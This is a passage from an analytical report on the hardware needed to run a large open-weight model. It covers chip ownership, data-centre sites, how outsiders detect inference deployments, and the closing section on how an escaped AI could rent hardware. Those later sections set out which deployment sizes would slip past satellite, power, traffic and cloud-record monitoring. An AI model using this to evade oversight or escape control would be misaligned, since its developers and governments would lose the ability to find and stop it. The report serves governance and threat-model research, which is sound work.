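A slow machine is less useful the more text the work involves. At the speeds above, and ignoring any slowdown from long contexts, the median step in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions (875 new tokens in, 214 out) would take a little over 2 seconds on the B300 server, 18 seconds on the Mac cluster, just over a minute on the server with two RTX 5090s and about 47 minutes on the laptop. An agent that needs a hundred such steps would take half an hour on the Mac cluster and more than three days on the laptop.

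Running more agents on a home machine slows each of them down. In the oMLX benchmark, going from one session to eight raised total output only from 20.8 to 48.4 tokens a second, so each session slowed to about 6. On the B300 server, 64 sessions together produced 17 times as much output as one.

Total output grows slowly as sessions are added because different sessions need different experts. Suppose the server with 500 GB per second of ordinary memory keeps only Kimi K3's experts in that memory, and routing is even. Reading the experts limits a single session to 19 tokens a second. Eight sessions use about 120 experts per layer instead of 16, so the server has to read 7.5 times as much data to produce eight times as many tokens, and the limit on total output rises only to 21 tokens a second. With 64 sessions, the limit is 32 tokens a second in total, or one token every two seconds for each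 session. Splitting the model between GPUs and ordinary memory speeds up a single session, but the experts stay in the slower memory, and a larger batch has to read more of them.

Better software can recover some of the loss. Wang and colleagues raise output by 50 percent by dividing the sessions into two groups, so that the GPU works on one group while the processors handle the experts for the other. More GPUs also help. KTransformers' documentation lists a total of 88 tokens a second for eight simultaneous requests to DeepSeek-R1, but the server used has eight data-center GPUs.

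Home machines are therefore suitable for work that one agent can do slowly, such as analyzing confidential documents overnight, and for researchers who want to examine a large model without sending data to a cloud company. The fastest are also good enough for one person to chat with. Home machines are a poor choice for anyone who needs many agents at once, including an AI trying to operate without its developer. Running 64 agents at 14.7 tokens a second each would take 64 Mac clusters, costing about $4 million at Ziskind's prices. One rented eight-GPU server can run 64 agents almost twice as fast for $18 to $24 an hour.

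## Who owns the facilities that can host these models

One replica of Kimi K3 fits on eight B300 GPUs, which cost about $340,000. The GPUs for a thousand replicas cost about $340 million, so far more organizations can host one replica than a thousand. No one has published a count of possible hosts, but chip sales put limits on the number. The best public sales figures are in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI.

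Epoch derives its figures mostly from chip makers' revenue and estimated prices. Most of the figures could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The figures cover all chips delivered, including some that are not yet running and any that have since been retired.

### Hosts for one replica

Kimi K3 fits in the memory of eight Nvidia B300s, or eight of AMD's MI325X, MI350X or MI355X chips. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, Nvidia had sold about 937,000 B300s by late October 2025, and AMD had sold about 132,000 of its three chips by the end of September. That is enough for about 134,000 groups of eight. The true number may be higher, because Epoch AI estimates 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs (B200s and B300s) in total, while Nvidia has disclosed about 3 million.

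Sales have grown a lot since then. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that could do the same number of 8-bit operations per second. A B300 is about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If Nvidia's sales grew at that rate and between two thirds and all of its new GPUs were B300s, it would have sold 5.3 to 7.6 million B300s by the end of September 2026, enough for 660,000 to 950,000 replicas. The real number is probably toward the lower end, because newer chips each have more computing power.

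Older chips can also host the model, but each copy needs more of them. By October 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.6 million B200s, enough for 100,000 copies at 16 chips each, and 4.3 million H100s and H200s, enough for at least 134,000 more.

The number of owners is harder to estimate. Epoch AI attributes more than 55 percent of Nvidia's recent data center revenue to five companies, which leaves at most 300,000 to 430,000 of the B300 groups for everyone else. There would be about 3,000 to 4,300 other owners if they had 100 groups each on average, but only a few hundred if they had 1,000 each. Nobody has measured the average, so the best estimate is hundreds to thousands of owners.

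### Hosts for one liquid-cooled rack

Most Blackwell GPUs are in 72-GPU racks. If all of them were, there would have been 35,000 racks by October 2025 based on Epoch's model, or 42,000 based on Nvidia's figure. Extending the sales trend gives at most 126,000 racks by September 2026.

One rack is estimated to cost between $2.6 million and $4 million. Apple, which is not one of the largest buyers of AI hardware, reportedly paid the higher price. A company of ordinary size could afford a rack, but few existing data centers have the power and cooling for one. Owners also tend to buy many racks at once. If owners outside the five largest companies had an average of 100 racks each, there would be fewer than 600 such owners.

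### Sites for a thousand replicas

A thousand replicas of a model, each running on eight B300s, need 14.5 MW in total for the servers. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, which have a combined capacity of 15.7 GW, or 159 MW on average. Nearly all of those already operating should be large enough to host the thousand replicas.

In September 2026, the 86 sites on Epoch's list held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the present list covers about the same share of power capacity, another 20 GW is at other sites. At 14.5 MW each, that would be almost 1,400 sites, so at most about 1,500 sites worldwide, including those on the list, could each host a thousand replicas. Many sites are much larger than this and others are too small, so the actual number is probably a few hundred.

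Serving customers economically takes a larger facility. A thousand replicas on 64 GPUs each would need about 120 MW, and by the same calculation at most 300 sites could have that much power. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW that companies have announced since early 2021, though they have not built all of them.

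| What a host needs | Existing hardware, autumn 2026 | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs with enough memory | 660,000 to 950,000 groups of B300s | Hundreds to thousands of owners |
| One 72-GPU rack | At most 126,000 racks | Probably hundreds of owners |
| 14.5 MW (1,000 replicas, 8 GPUs each) | Most of the 99 known sites, plus others | About 100 to 1,500 sites |
| 120 MW (1,000 replicas, 64 GPUs each) | Some of the 99 known sites, plus others | At most 300 sites |

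### Who owns the computing power

Five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. The remaining quarter belonged to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and many others.

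Epoch credits Google with all TPUs and Amazon with all of Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia's chips take more work:

1. Nvidia regularly discloses what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half.
2. Epoch divides this share among the companies using analysts' estimates, which gave Microsoft about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024 and Meta about 11 percent.
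3. It checks the result against each company's capital spending. Keeping Meta at 11 percent in 2025 would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI boom, so Epoch raised the figure to about 13 percent.
4. It converts revenue into chips, allowing for the lower prices that hyperscalers pay. A simulation then varies the uncertain inputs many times to produce a range.

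The estimate for Oracle is less reliable than the others because few analysts cover its purchases. A company's share of computing power can also differ from its share of the model replicas that the world's chips could hold, because a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s but has 3.6 times the memory of one H100.

An Epoch AI newsletter put the five companies' share lower, at about two thirds, up from roughly 60 percent at the start of 2024. The difference from 71 percent is small compared with the uncertainty in the underlying sales data. The "over 60%" on another Epoch page is the share of the world's AI computing power that comes from Nvidia chips, whoever owns them.

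Epoch has not yet published a final share for any quarter of 2026, and the signs are mixed. Nvidia's sales growth in the quarter that ended in January came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers. Shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But Broadcom, Google's supplier, also planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic this year.

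### Owners, renters and users

Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a list of owners is a poor guide to who runs the leading models. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the hardware five developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

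| Developer | Computing power used (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is based on its disclosed total power capacity, 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The company used about half of its computing power for inference that year. That half is equivalent to roughly 345,000 B300s, enough to load 43,000 replicas of a model the size of Kimi K3.

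The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Google also rents out many of its chips.

Most AI computing power does not serve these five developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026). Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' total in the September table is 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of the higher figure and 51 percent of the lower one. Epoch's conclusion therefore holds unless installation takes around six months or longer. The remaining computing power probably goes to smaller developers, companies that serve open-weight models, recommendation systems,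 and AI for images, biology and robotics.

OpenAI and Anthropic may come to use a larger share of the world's computing power. Each year, OpenAI has quadrupled its computing power while the world total has roughly tripled. In Epoch's illustration, if the two companies start with a combined 20 percent of the total and these growth rates hold, they reach 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. Epoch doubts that the trend can last that long, because the developers would run out of chips to rent from others.

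One company can own the building, another can operate the model, and a third can have developed it. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on hardware over which OpenAI has no operational control. Epoch estimates that including this hardware would add about 25 percent to OpenAI's total. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis owned by its competitor SpaceXAI. Anyone who wanted to shut down every running copy of a leading model would need the cooperation of several companies.

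### The largest sites

Colossus 2, also in Memphis, was the largest AI data center at the end of November 2026, according to Epoch AI. The power figures cover only computing hardware.

| Site | Owner | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1.02 million |
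| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.77 million |

The order at the top is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's capacity at about 946 MW in September and again in early November, when its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first. Epoch has since raised its Colossus 2 estimate by almost a third. It expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and the top two differ by less than that.

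If all of Colossus 2's computing power came from B300s, the site could hold about 73,000 replicas of Kimi K3. Facilities can rank differently by electricity use than by computing power. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, uses more electricity than Abilene but has a fifth less computing power, because its Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt.

Several sites will grow well beyond this size. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest under construction, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, and New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW that year.

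### The split by country

Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch estimated these shares from customs records and, for China, also counted chips made there. Texas has the most large sites on Epoch's list, with 15, followed by Ohio and Virginia with seven each. Outside the US, the list includes two sites in Malaysia.

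The 10 percent figure for China is twice the share that Chinese companies own in Epoch's data, which excludes smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Including them would raise the Chinese share at the end of 2025 to about 8 percent, close to the customs-based figure.

China's sites are also smaller. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and a capacity of 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Its computing power is about 5 percent of Colossus 2's. That is still plenty for inference, since Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips with 128 GB of memory each. At 16 chips per replica, they could hold around 6,500 replicas of Kimi K3, if the serving software supports the chips.

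*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can rent many of these systems remotely, so a data center's location doesn't show who uses it. Epoch's figures for Chinese ownership exclude any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Renting a node

All five hyperscalers except Meta rent computing power to outside customers, as do smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Hyperstack. Eight B300s rent for the $18 to $24 an hour given earlier, about a third of the price of Hyperstack's 32 H100s, even though a single H100 rents for less than a B300. Renting a thousand nodes of eight B300s each would cost $160 million to $210 million a year.

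A company with enough money may still be unable to get that many chips. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30 percent in 2026, and it suspected that purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the cause. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the full payment covered only Colossus 1, it would come to $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, while Hyperstack charges $2 an hour for an H100. The true rate is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium to get so much capacity at once. According to Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI mostly uses long-term contracts, which keep those chips off the market for years.

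US law restricts the export of advanced chips more tightly than their rental. Chinese customers can generally use chips in data centers outside China through a cloud service, as Epoch AI explains in its work on smuggling. These customers still face limits on what they may use the chips for and screening against sanctions lists, but a newly founded company with an unknown owner could pass the screening.

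A know-your-customer rule would make cloud companies verify who their customers are, as banks must. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without something like this, the US government cannot know how China uses rented computing power or enforce the rules it already has. The lack of such a rule would also help anyone else who wanted to hide behind a company name. Large rentals are probably less exposed to this problem, because a provider that commits thousands of GPUs to one customer for years has to find out whether that customer can pay. The provider has less reason to check someone who rents a single node for a day, because the financial risk is small.

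### Ownership, sites and access

Hosting is most concentrated by ownership and much less concentrated by site. Extending the sales trend for all chip makers gives a world total of about 42 million H100-equivalents in September 2026. On that estimate, Colossus 2 has about 3.5 percent of the total, and the five largest sites together have less than 12 percent.

The number of potential suppliers depends on how much hardware a customer wants. A thousand minimum-size replicas of Kimi K3 need about 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.05 percent of the world total. Only a few companies can rent out 100,000 GPUs at once, and they know their largest customers well. Many more companies can rent out a single node.

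If the five hyperscalers checked every customer strictly, their checks would cover about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Another quarter belongs neither to them nor to Chinese companies. Assuming the shares have not changed since 2025, that quarter is about 10 million H100-equivalents, which in B300s would be enough for roughly 500,000 replicas. Checks meant to keep someone from renting even one node would therefore have to include the smaller cloud companies.

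## What a large inference deployment reveals to outsiders

A site with thousands of model replicas needs a large building, rows of cooling equipment, a high-capacity grid connection and hundreds of millions or billions of dollars' worth of chips. Anyone can find some of these signs in satellite images or public records, but only the power company, chip maker or cloud provider can see others. Most are harder to detect in smaller deployments, and very few show which model is running.

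### Building work and cooling equipment

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels 10 meters wide, fine enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* prices a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so a newspaper or a small research group can afford to watch a few sites.

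Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: fan-equipped cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Epoch's researchers usually start with a hint about where to look. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

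Finding an AI data center is much harder without a hint about where to look. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. The images may not even distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, although cooling equipment helps. The Federation of American Scientists likewise finds that images are better for monitoring a known site than for discovering a new one.

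Outsiders can also use images to check what companies announce. On April 21, 2025, the builder Khazna said the steel structures of its 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of a site's power. Epoch AI works it out in five steps:

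1. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans.
2. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
3. They multiply this by the number of units and divide by an allowance for other sources of heat, such as power supplies and lighting. The result is the peak power of the computing equipment.
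4. They multiply again, by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners unless they have better information, to get the peak power of the whole facility.
5. To estimate the number of chips, they divide the computing power in watts by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. The owner's known chip purchases suggest which chips to assume.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model puts their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, implies about 212 MW. Few estimates are this close. Based on product specifications, they can be too high or too low by up to a factor of two.

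Epoch had more evidence for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Images show rows of chillers with 24 fans each, as well as substations and gas turbines, and the developer, Crusoe, had published figures for power and GPUs. Six estimates of the total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Its usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 in 80 percent of cases, would give a range of 105 to 206 MW.

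Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Epoch first mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

The method works best for large sites. Epoch's list covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. It omits many sites below 100 MW. The Federation of American Scientists limits its analysis to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller data centers often lack a distinctive appearance.

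### Heat and exhaust

Thermal satellite images can show whether a finished building is in use. Friedland (2025) found that an Atlanta data center was visibly warmer than its surroundings in Landsat 8 images. SatVu, which sells sharper thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images often show a site starting up days or weeks before any public announcement.

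The main limit of thermal imaging is that analysts need other information to tell AI accelerators from bitcoin machines, because both turn electricity into heat. For example, SatVu (2025) presented a thermal image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, that showed its cooling systems and substations at work, but the site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company.

Sites that burn their own fuel also emit air pollution that outsiders may be able to measure. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used NASA's TEMPO instrument to measure pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, about 1.5 km from the data center. TEMPO observes the contiguous United States every hour, but each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km. Colossus 2 had a computing load of nearly 1 GW at the time, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for a much smaller plant.

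A single eight-GPU server gives off 14.5 kW of heat, about as much as full sunlight delivers to 15 square meters of roof. No satellite could distinguish that from the heat of an occupied building.

### Grid connection and electricity use

The power company knows a site's electricity use most precisely, because it sizes the connection and reads the meter. Some of this information becomes public. In 2024, the Memphis utility published a satellite image of the first Colossus site that marked an 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. Later images showed a third substation, similar in size to the planned one, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility confirmed that xAI had requested that amount.

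In the United States, data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and Epoch AI uses these permits to find how many generators a site has and their capacity. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less. Permits also let outsiders check for violations. Aerial photographs from early 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had been seeking permits to operate 15.

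One node needs about 20 kW including cooling, less than a typical fast charger for electric cars. A hundred replicas need about 2 MW, a substantial load for one customer but not an unusual one, since factories and hospitals can use as much. Ten thousand replicas at one site need about 200 MW, more than either of the large Memphis substations supplies.

### How inference differs from training

A training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks or months, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' waking hours. A strong daily rhythm in a site's electricity use therefore suggests inference. A steady load could come from either training or inference, because an inference service has a flatter load if it has customers on every continent or runs agents overnight.

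Power use also varies over seconds. Chips in a training run calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use can rise and fall together. Inference replicas work independently, so their fluctuations partly cancel out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that power measurements may be enough to distinguish model development from deployment, but considers them too coarse to identify a particular kind of either. It lists predicting a given workload's power pattern as an open research problem.

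*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. An inference site that mainly serves users in one region might not fit that pattern, because its load could vary with the time of day.

Because replicas are independent, inference has less need for a single large site than training does. Ten thousand replicas spread over a hundred ordinary data centers would need about 2 MW at each, far below the size at which satellite analysis works well.

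### Network traffic

Inference for outside users requires a constant exchange of data over the internet, whereas training produces enormous traffic between chips, little of which has to leave the site. The data center's internet provider can see how much data passes, when, and between which addresses, though encryption normally hides the content.

Text is compact, so even a large deployment sends out little data. In Openzeka's test, one eight-GPU server generated 1,759 tokens a second. At about four bytes of text per token, that is 56 kilobits a second, roughly the data rate of one telephone call. Ten thousand such servers would send out about 0.6 gigabits a second.

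Agents can generate much more incoming traffic because their software may resend the whole conversation with every call. The median call in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions had about 120,000 tokens of context, or 480 KB of text, and produced 214 tokens. If all of the server's output came from such calls, it would receive about 32 megabits a second, about as much as a few high-definition video streams. Ten thousand servers would receive about 320 gigabits a second, which their network providers would certainly notice. These figures are somewhat high because long contexts slow the server's output.

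Traffic volume alone is weak evidence at any of these sizes, because a video service or a busy website can produce the same amount. The provider would need to know more about the customer to tell an inference deployment from either one.

### Chip purchases and shipments

Chip and server makers know their direct customers, and customs offices record shipments across borders, but neither necessarily knows where a chip is a year later. Smuggling tests how well governments track chips, because US export rules give officials a strong reason to follow chips that might reach China.

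Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected allegations from indictments and news reports about roughly 157,000 chips diverted or missing by the end of 2025, with the combined computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that power. In one, reporters found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

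Epoch estimated the total in two ways. The first scales up the known cases using an assumed detection rate, with a median of about 25 percent, and gives 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and gives 700,000. Together they give the median of 660,000 mentioned earlier, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its plausible values run from 10 to 80 percent.

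Other evidence points to large gaps in tracking. The US think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

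Epoch's median estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, enough for more than 14,000 replicas of Kimi K3 even if each replica took 32 chips, as it does on H100s. Governments can therefore lose track of enough hardware for a deployment of that size. Many buyers presumably share these chips, though, so the estimate doesn't mean that a single deployment that large went unnoticed.

### Chips that report their location

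Chips could report their locations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as a way for owners to prove cheaply that they still have the chips they bought. Regulators could use the reports only for information, or combine them with a mechanism that stops chips from working in prohibited places.

One possible way to locate a chip is to measure how long it takes to reply to a server at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 km away. Measurements from several servers can narrow down the area, which may be enough to identify a country or region but not a building.

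Location reports are only as reliable as the security of the chip that sends them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the protocols relatively straightforward but doubts that current chips could resist tampering. O'Gara and colleagues also say privacy protections are needed, because the reports could expose sensitive information about a chip's owner. Even an accurate location report contains no information about the model the chip is running.

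### Searching for undeclared chips

Baker and colleagues consider a more ambitious system, in which countries agree on rules for AI and declare their large groups of chips. Inspectors then have to check that no country has left any out. Baker and colleagues prefer to track chips rather than electricity, because electricity has many other uses.

The paper's main technical proposal is a chain of custody, in which inspectors would check the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, using cameras and identification numbers that are hard to fake. Another option is chips or servers that refuse to run work that breaks the rules. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work could add evidence. Satellite images, financial audits and information from suppliers would only supplement these methods, because the paper considers them too easy to circumvent.

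A short calculation shows how much random checks depend on size. If inspectors check a share s of all chips and m chips are missing, then

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − s)^m

Suppose the register lists 5.3 million B300s, the low end of the earlier estimate of Nvidia's sales. If the 80,000 GPUs needed for 10,000 replicas are missing, inspectors who check about 200 chips have a 95 percent chance of finding a gap. To have the same chance, they would have to check about 20,000 chips if the 800 GPUs for 100 replicas were missing, and about 1.7 million if a single node were missing. Ordinary record-keeping errors make the smaller cases even harder to detect. If lost paperwork or unrecorded scrapping left one chip in a thousand unaccounted for, 5,300 chips would appear to be missing anyway.

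Baker and colleagues therefore aim to detect thousands of high-end chips in use for several months, whether at one site or many, and might exempt owners of small quantities. They acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even if it doesn't run at large scale. Chips already sold are another difficulty because inspectors would have to trace them. Many of the proposed technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested, and the study is a working paper without formal peer review.

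Detection methods that rely on people also work better for large projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, any of whom might report a violation. A small deployment takes only a few people, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number needed for large ones.

### Cloud records and the identity of the model

Cloud providers have the most detailed records, which are useful even for a deployment as small as a single GPU. A provider knows which account rented which machines and for how long, who paid, and usually how much data went in and out. Outsiders normally can't see these records.

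A provider that sells access to a model it runs itself knows which model it is, but one that rents out whole servers may not, because the customer loads the weights. Memory use is a poor clue to which model is running. In AMD's set-up for Kimi K3, the serving software can reserve up to 93 percent of each chip's memory, but it could reserve as much for a smaller model, which would leave more of that memory for sessions.

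Outsiders can be unsure who uses even a well-known site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's computing equipment at 237 MW and names Google as the owner of the chips, but identifies Google DeepMind as the user only speculatively. Testing a company's public service doesn't answer the question either, since it gives no information about models the company uses internally.

Outsiders need access to the hardware or the operator's cooperation to confirm which model runs on a group of chips. Baker and colleagues describe three approaches. Chips could sign records of the work they do, separate devices could log samples of the data passing between chips, or inspectors could rerun randomly chosen pieces of work on trusted machines and compare the results.

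### One node, 100 replicas and 10,000 replicas

The table applies these signs to replicas of Kimi K3 on eight B300s each. The purchase prices cover only the GPUs.

| Sign | One node | 100 replicas | 10,000 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Nothing | Probably nothing distinctive | Clear at one site, weak if spread over many |
| Electricity | About 20 kW, unremarkable | About 2 MW, a substantial customer | About 200 MW, a major grid connection if at one site |
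| Outgoing text | 56 kilobits a second | 5.6 megabits a second | 0.6 gigabits a second |
| GPU purchase | $340,000 | $34 million | $3.4 billion |
| Cloud records, if rented | One small account | A large customer | One of the provider's largest customers |

The GPUs for 10,000 replicas would cost more than the $2.5 billion of servers in the largest smuggling case that Epoch AI lists. A purchase that large would be hard to overlook even if the chips went to a hundred buildings. An order for 100 replicas would be much less conspicuous. In one alleged smuggling case, a $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, but the hardware for 100 replicas would cost only about a quarter of that.

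All of this assumes that the 100 replicas run on new hardware. If they ran inside an existing 200 MW data center, they would use about 1 percent of its power, while Epoch's estimate for such a site could easily be off by 40 percent. Satellite images and electricity bills would not reveal them, so finding them would depend on the site operator's records.

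## An AI that must find its own hardware

An AI that left its developer's data center would need somewhere else to run. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that means at least one eight-GPU server of a recent type, or several older ones. Some researchers find this reassuring, for reasons that fit into three premises:

1. Capable models need specialized hardware.
2. Few parties own that hardware.
3. The owners, or governments, can notice an unwanted user and cut it off.

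If all three are true, an AI that left its developer's machines could not run at scale for long.

### Who makes this argument

*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that overseeing the largest users of computing power can address the most severe risks, but only "at least for a time", because rising efficiency later brings the same abilities within reach of owners with less computing power.

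Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a newer reason. If AI systems get more of their ability from long calculations when they are used, having the weights is worth less without the chips to run them. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also argues that access to computing power would then matter more, and possession of the weights somewhat less.

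The argument is most convincing when limited to the claim that an escaped AI would stay small. OpenAI's inference hardware at the end of 2025 could have held about 43,000 replicas of a Kimi K3-sized model, enough for roughly 2 million sessions. An escaped AI with 1,000 sessions would have 0.05 percent as many as OpenAI alone, and OpenAI could use its own models for defense.

### The cost of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 sessions

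An eight-GPU B300 server can run about 50 agents with 100,000 tokens of context each, slightly fewer than the limit calculated earlier for AMD's chips. The agents would run at a useful speed. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), by the GPU rental company Spheron, reports 2,073 tokens a second for 64 simultaneous requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer version of the same size, or about 32 tokens a second per request.

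SemiAnalysis put the rental price of eight B300s at $18 to $24 an hour in August, while Spheron charged $53.92 on November 12. The table uses the full range from $18 to $53.92 and assumes nonstop use. Cooling and electrical losses would add 30 to 52 percent to the power.

| Sessions | B300 servers | Server power | Rent per year | Price of the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 14.5 kW | $160,000 to $470,000 | $340,000 |
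| 1,000 | 20 | 290 kW | $3.2 to $9.4 million | $6.8 million |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 29 MW | $320 to $940 million | $680 million |

These numbers may be optimistic. CoreWeave tested Kimi K3 on long agent tasks with at most 32 users on 16 GPUs. If 32 were the practical limit, the two larger deployments would need about three times as much hardware.

On a full server, each session costs $3,200 to $9,400 a year. An agent that could reliably do paid work online, even at a low wage, would earn enough to cover that. The price of hardware is therefore a weak barrier for an AI that can earn money, and the argument has to depend on the other two premises, which concern who owns the machines and who is watching them.

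### Rented machines

The AI could run ten sessions on one rented server, and a cloud company has little financial reason to investigate a customer that small. Running a thousand sessions would make the AI a substantial customer, but still one of many. Running 100,000 would require 16,000 GPUs, which few companies can supply, and those companies would want to know who was paying.

The market also makes large rentals difficult. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that the world's capacity to generate tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. At Spheron, the price of the cheapest H100 rentals doubled in one afternoon, and offers of several chips without a long contract disappeared. The provider can take back the cheapest rentals without notice. If it reclaims one of a replica's eight GPUs, the replica stops and has to load its weights again on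 a new set of chips.

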